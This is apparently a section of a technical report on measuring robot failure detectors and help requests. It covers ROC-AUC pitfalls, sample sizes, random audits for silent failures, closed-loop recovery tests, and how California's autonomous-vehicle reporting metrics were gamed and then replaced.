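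Evaluations should report the person's time along with the help rate. In Telrandhe and Sharma's test of a retry limit, the arm succeeded in 79% of attempts without the limit and 66% with it, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Human time per success rose from 2.3 seconds without the limit to 10.4 seconds with it. Evaluations should also record how the person spent that time, since most of it in this test had nothing to do with the limit.

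### Why ROC-AUC can flatter a late detector

ROC-AUC for whole runs often uses the highest failure score in each run, regardless of when it occurs. If the score jumps only after a bowl breaks, every failed run will score higher than every successful one, and the ROC-AUC will be a perfect 1 even though every alarm came too late to prevent the break.

Run length can also reveal which runs failed, as in the LIBERO recordings described earlier. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' simulations, a score based only on the number of steps reached a ROC-AUC of 1.000. The stalled-arm detector's ROC-AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers used only an early part of each run.

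When a recording stops can also affect how well a detector scores. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compared simulated failures, where about two thirds of the frames came after the failure began, with failures on a real robot, where the operator stopped the run about two seconds after the failure began. Trained on equally few runs, the detector had a median ROC-AUC between 0.86 and 1.00 in simulation, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 on the robot's two tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to how much of each failure was recorded.

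An approver should ask for the early detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the robot will use. Podolinsky and colleagues measured VLA-TuG this way. If nobody has marked when the failures began, the metric in *VLA-FAIL*, which combines precision with detection time, is a reasonable substitute.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the detector truly misses 1% of failures. The chance that it misses none of 300 is

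$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If a test includes 300 failed runs and the robot misses none of them, the approver can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of failed runs. The last column shows how many total runs it takes to collect that many failures when 2% of runs fail.

| Failed runs, none missed | Miss rate is below | Total runs needed |
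|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15,000 |

At one minute per run, including the reset, 15,000 runs take 250 hours. If the detector misses one failure, supporting the same claim takes about 473 failed runs, or nearly 24,000 runs in all.

Tests on real robots are usually near the top of this table. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* trained its detectors on at most 11 failures of one real-robot task and 14 of another. One detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.84, with an uncertainty range from 0.64 to 1.00.

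The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested each policy on 481 task variants, but these came from only ten basic tasks. Allowing for this doubled the upper end of their range for one detector's cost. So 300 failures from ten tasks are weaker evidence than 300 from a hundred tasks. Deliberately difficult scenes produce failures faster, but the 1% limit then applies only to failures in similar scenes.

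### Finding the failures nobody reviews

Suppose a fleet of household robots completes 10,000 runs in a month. Alarms sound in 400 of them, and staff review those runs, confirming 180 failures. Nobody reviews the other 9,600, so the records count them as successes. The detection rate appears to be 100% because the only failures on record are the ones that set off an alarm.

To estimate the rest, staff can pick 480 of the unflagged runs at random and watch them in full. If 3 of these turn out to be failures, the estimate for all the unflagged runs is

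$$\frac{3}{480}\times 9{,}600 = 60$$

silent failures. The detection rate is then 180 out of 240, or 75%. Three failures are a small sample, though, and the true number of silent failures could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 175, which puts the detection rate between 51% and 94%. An audit four times as large that found 12 failures would narrow the range to between 63% and 85%. Even if the first audit had found none, there could still be about 60 silent failures.

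Staff can use their time better by checking a larger share of the runs that nearly set off the alarm, provided they weight the results to account for this. Suppose they find 4 failures in 240 of the 960 highest-scoring unflagged runs, and 1 in 240 of the other 8,640. Scaling each count up to its group gives estimates of 16 and 36 failures, or 52 in total. Treating all 480 checked runs as one random sample would give 100.

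Relying on complaints would miss failures that nobody noticed. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the DMV had learned of immobilised robotaxis only from social media and news reports. It also cites a San Francisco transport agency's warning that the reported stops were probably a fraction of the total, because most reports concerned late-night hours, when few people are around to notice.

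### Whether acting on the alarm helps

In *closed-loop* testing, someone or something responds to each alarm, and the alarm counts as useful only if the stop, retry or human answer leads to a better outcome. Recordings can't show whether a response would have helped, because they contain only what happened without it.

A simulator can replay the same moment with different responses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the full state of the simulator and the policy at each new action chunk. They restarted from these points 128,340 times, either letting the policy carry on or first running a short script that paused the arm, sometimes opened the gripper, and backed away. In 66 failed runs by a version of OpenVLA, they looked for any moment from which the robot would probably still succeed. They found one in 14 runs when the policy carried on, and in 33 when the script ran first. In 32 runs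 they found no such moment with either response, so even the earliest alarm would have been of little use if these were the only two responses available.

They also calculated when it pays to stop and start again. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only time. They priced a reset at ten times the cost of a typical successful run. By that measure, stopping a failed run at its very start saves about 0.23 resets, while a needless stop costs about 1.24. With 13.7% of runs failing, a perfect detector breaks even at a false-alarm rate $f$ where

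$$0.137\times 0.23 = 0.863\times 1.24\,f,$$

which gives about 2.9%. Across the two policies, the limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%. Measures of accuracy and timing favoured the real detectors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in none of 15 did stopping at their alarms clearly cost less than never intervening.

These failures were all simulated runs that timed out, and none broke anything. A detector can raise more false alarms and still be worth using when failures are more serious or more common. With a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, the *SAFE*-style detector did produce a small saving.

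Several teams have measured the whole loop on real robots. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a robot that packed reels in 40 trials and had 18 failures. The monitor detected 15, and the robot recovered from 13 of those, so the loop fixed 72% of all failures. The robot completed 35 trials and never started a recovery needlessly. With only 18 failures, though, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 96%. The false-alarm rate could be as high as 13%, because perhaps as few as 22 trials were free of failures.

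*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) compared rubbish-collecting robots that worked alone, asked people for help, or ran entirely by remote control. Robots working alone often repeated a failed action, and sometimes kept searching without detecting that they had dropped the object. Robots that could ask for help made more progress, and on the easiest level they came close to full remote control. But they could ask only about failures they had detected.

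A poor failure detector can make a robot perform worse. When Pacaud and colleagues used a general vision-language model to check a real robot arm's work, the model's mistakes disrupted runs that were going well. Their own Guardian model, trained on failures, did better on the arm and raised the average success rate in simulation from 45% to 54%.

### Request counts as a target

Companies have good commercial reasons to reduce requests. If robots ask half as often, one assistant can look after about twice as many robots, and customers wait less. Koopman accepts this, and says robotaxi companies are really racing to reduce human attention enough to be profitable without causing a catastrophe. But he argues that counting requests works against safety if there is pressure to minimise them, because a car should ask when the risk warrants it, even if that makes it look less efficient.

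The quickest way to reduce requests is to raise the alarm threshold. In the original bowl example, the robot made 31 requests in 100 runs, 24 of them useful, and had 6 silent failures. A higher threshold might cut requests to 15, 13 of them useful, but silent failures would rise to 17.

California had a similar problem with *disengagements*, the moments when a test driver takes over from a self-driving car because of a technical failure or a safety concern. Companies had to report them every year from 2014. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis", but the industry and the press closely followed miles per disengagement.

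Miles per disengagement was a poor measure of whether the cars recognised their own limits, because it counted two kinds of disengagement alike. HackerNoon's *Why Miles per Disengagement Misses the Point* explains that a disengagement happened either when the car detected a problem and called for a person, or when the driver noticed bad behaviour and took over.

Companies could also easily improve the number without improving the car. According to an insider's account on HackerNoon, management at Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company, displayed the figure prominently because investors cared about it, and it rose for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer rode along and found that the truck still had problems. The safety driver had stopped intervening unless other traffic was in danger, thinking this helped the company. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving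 Cars Is Broken* reports that Kyle Vogt of Cruise complained that the metric also led companies to test in easier places.

California dropped the reports in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that they gave no "meaningful safety insights" and included precautionary takeovers. Companies now report system failures that make a test driver take over, hard braking during tests, and immobilisations, in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. These rules should put less pressure on test drivers, because a cautious takeover no longer counts against the company. But a stop that a remote assistant resolves with advice isn't an immobilisation, so the new reports won't show how often cars ask for help, a number that Senator Markey's investigation also couldn't obtain.

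A company still needs to count requests to plan its staffing. It should not reward anyone for lowering the count unless random audits show that silent failures have not increased.

### Warning signs after deployment

A test describes the robot, its software and its surroundings only as they were at the time. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) describes how UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars, calls for continued measurements to check that the original assumptions still hold and that the responses to faults still work.

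If a robot asks for help less often but fails as often as before, that suggests its detector is missing more failures. For example, if requests drop from 400 to 200 a month while reviews and audits together still indicate about 240 failures, the robot hasn't become more capable. When a robot is improving, its success rate rises as human involvement falls. *Recova* (2026) reports four rounds of training on drawing a mahjong tile, in which human takeovers fell from 7 of 8 episodes to 0 of 7, and the share of episodes the robot completed itself rose from 12.5% to 85.7%.

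*Clusters of requests* point to a shared cause, such as a power cut or a faulty update. If a fleet averages 10 independent requests an hour, an hour with 25 or more would occur by chance less than once every two years. Staff should look for what those robots have in common before answering the requests one by one. In California, companies must state in their immobilisation reports whether several of their vehicles were stuck at once, which should help regulators spot such events.

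*Drift in the failure scores* can be visible before anyone has labelled a new run. If conditions are the same and failures are rare, about half of new runs should have peak scores above the median for successful calibration runs. Among 400 new runs, about 200 should, give or take 20. A count of 240 suggests that the robot, its surroundings or the mix of tasks has changed, and needless requests will probably increase. A count of 160 is more worrying because it may look like an improvement. If a software update has lowered all the scores, failures that used to set off the alarm may now stay below the threshold, and the company should audit more of the unflagged runs until it has recalibrated.
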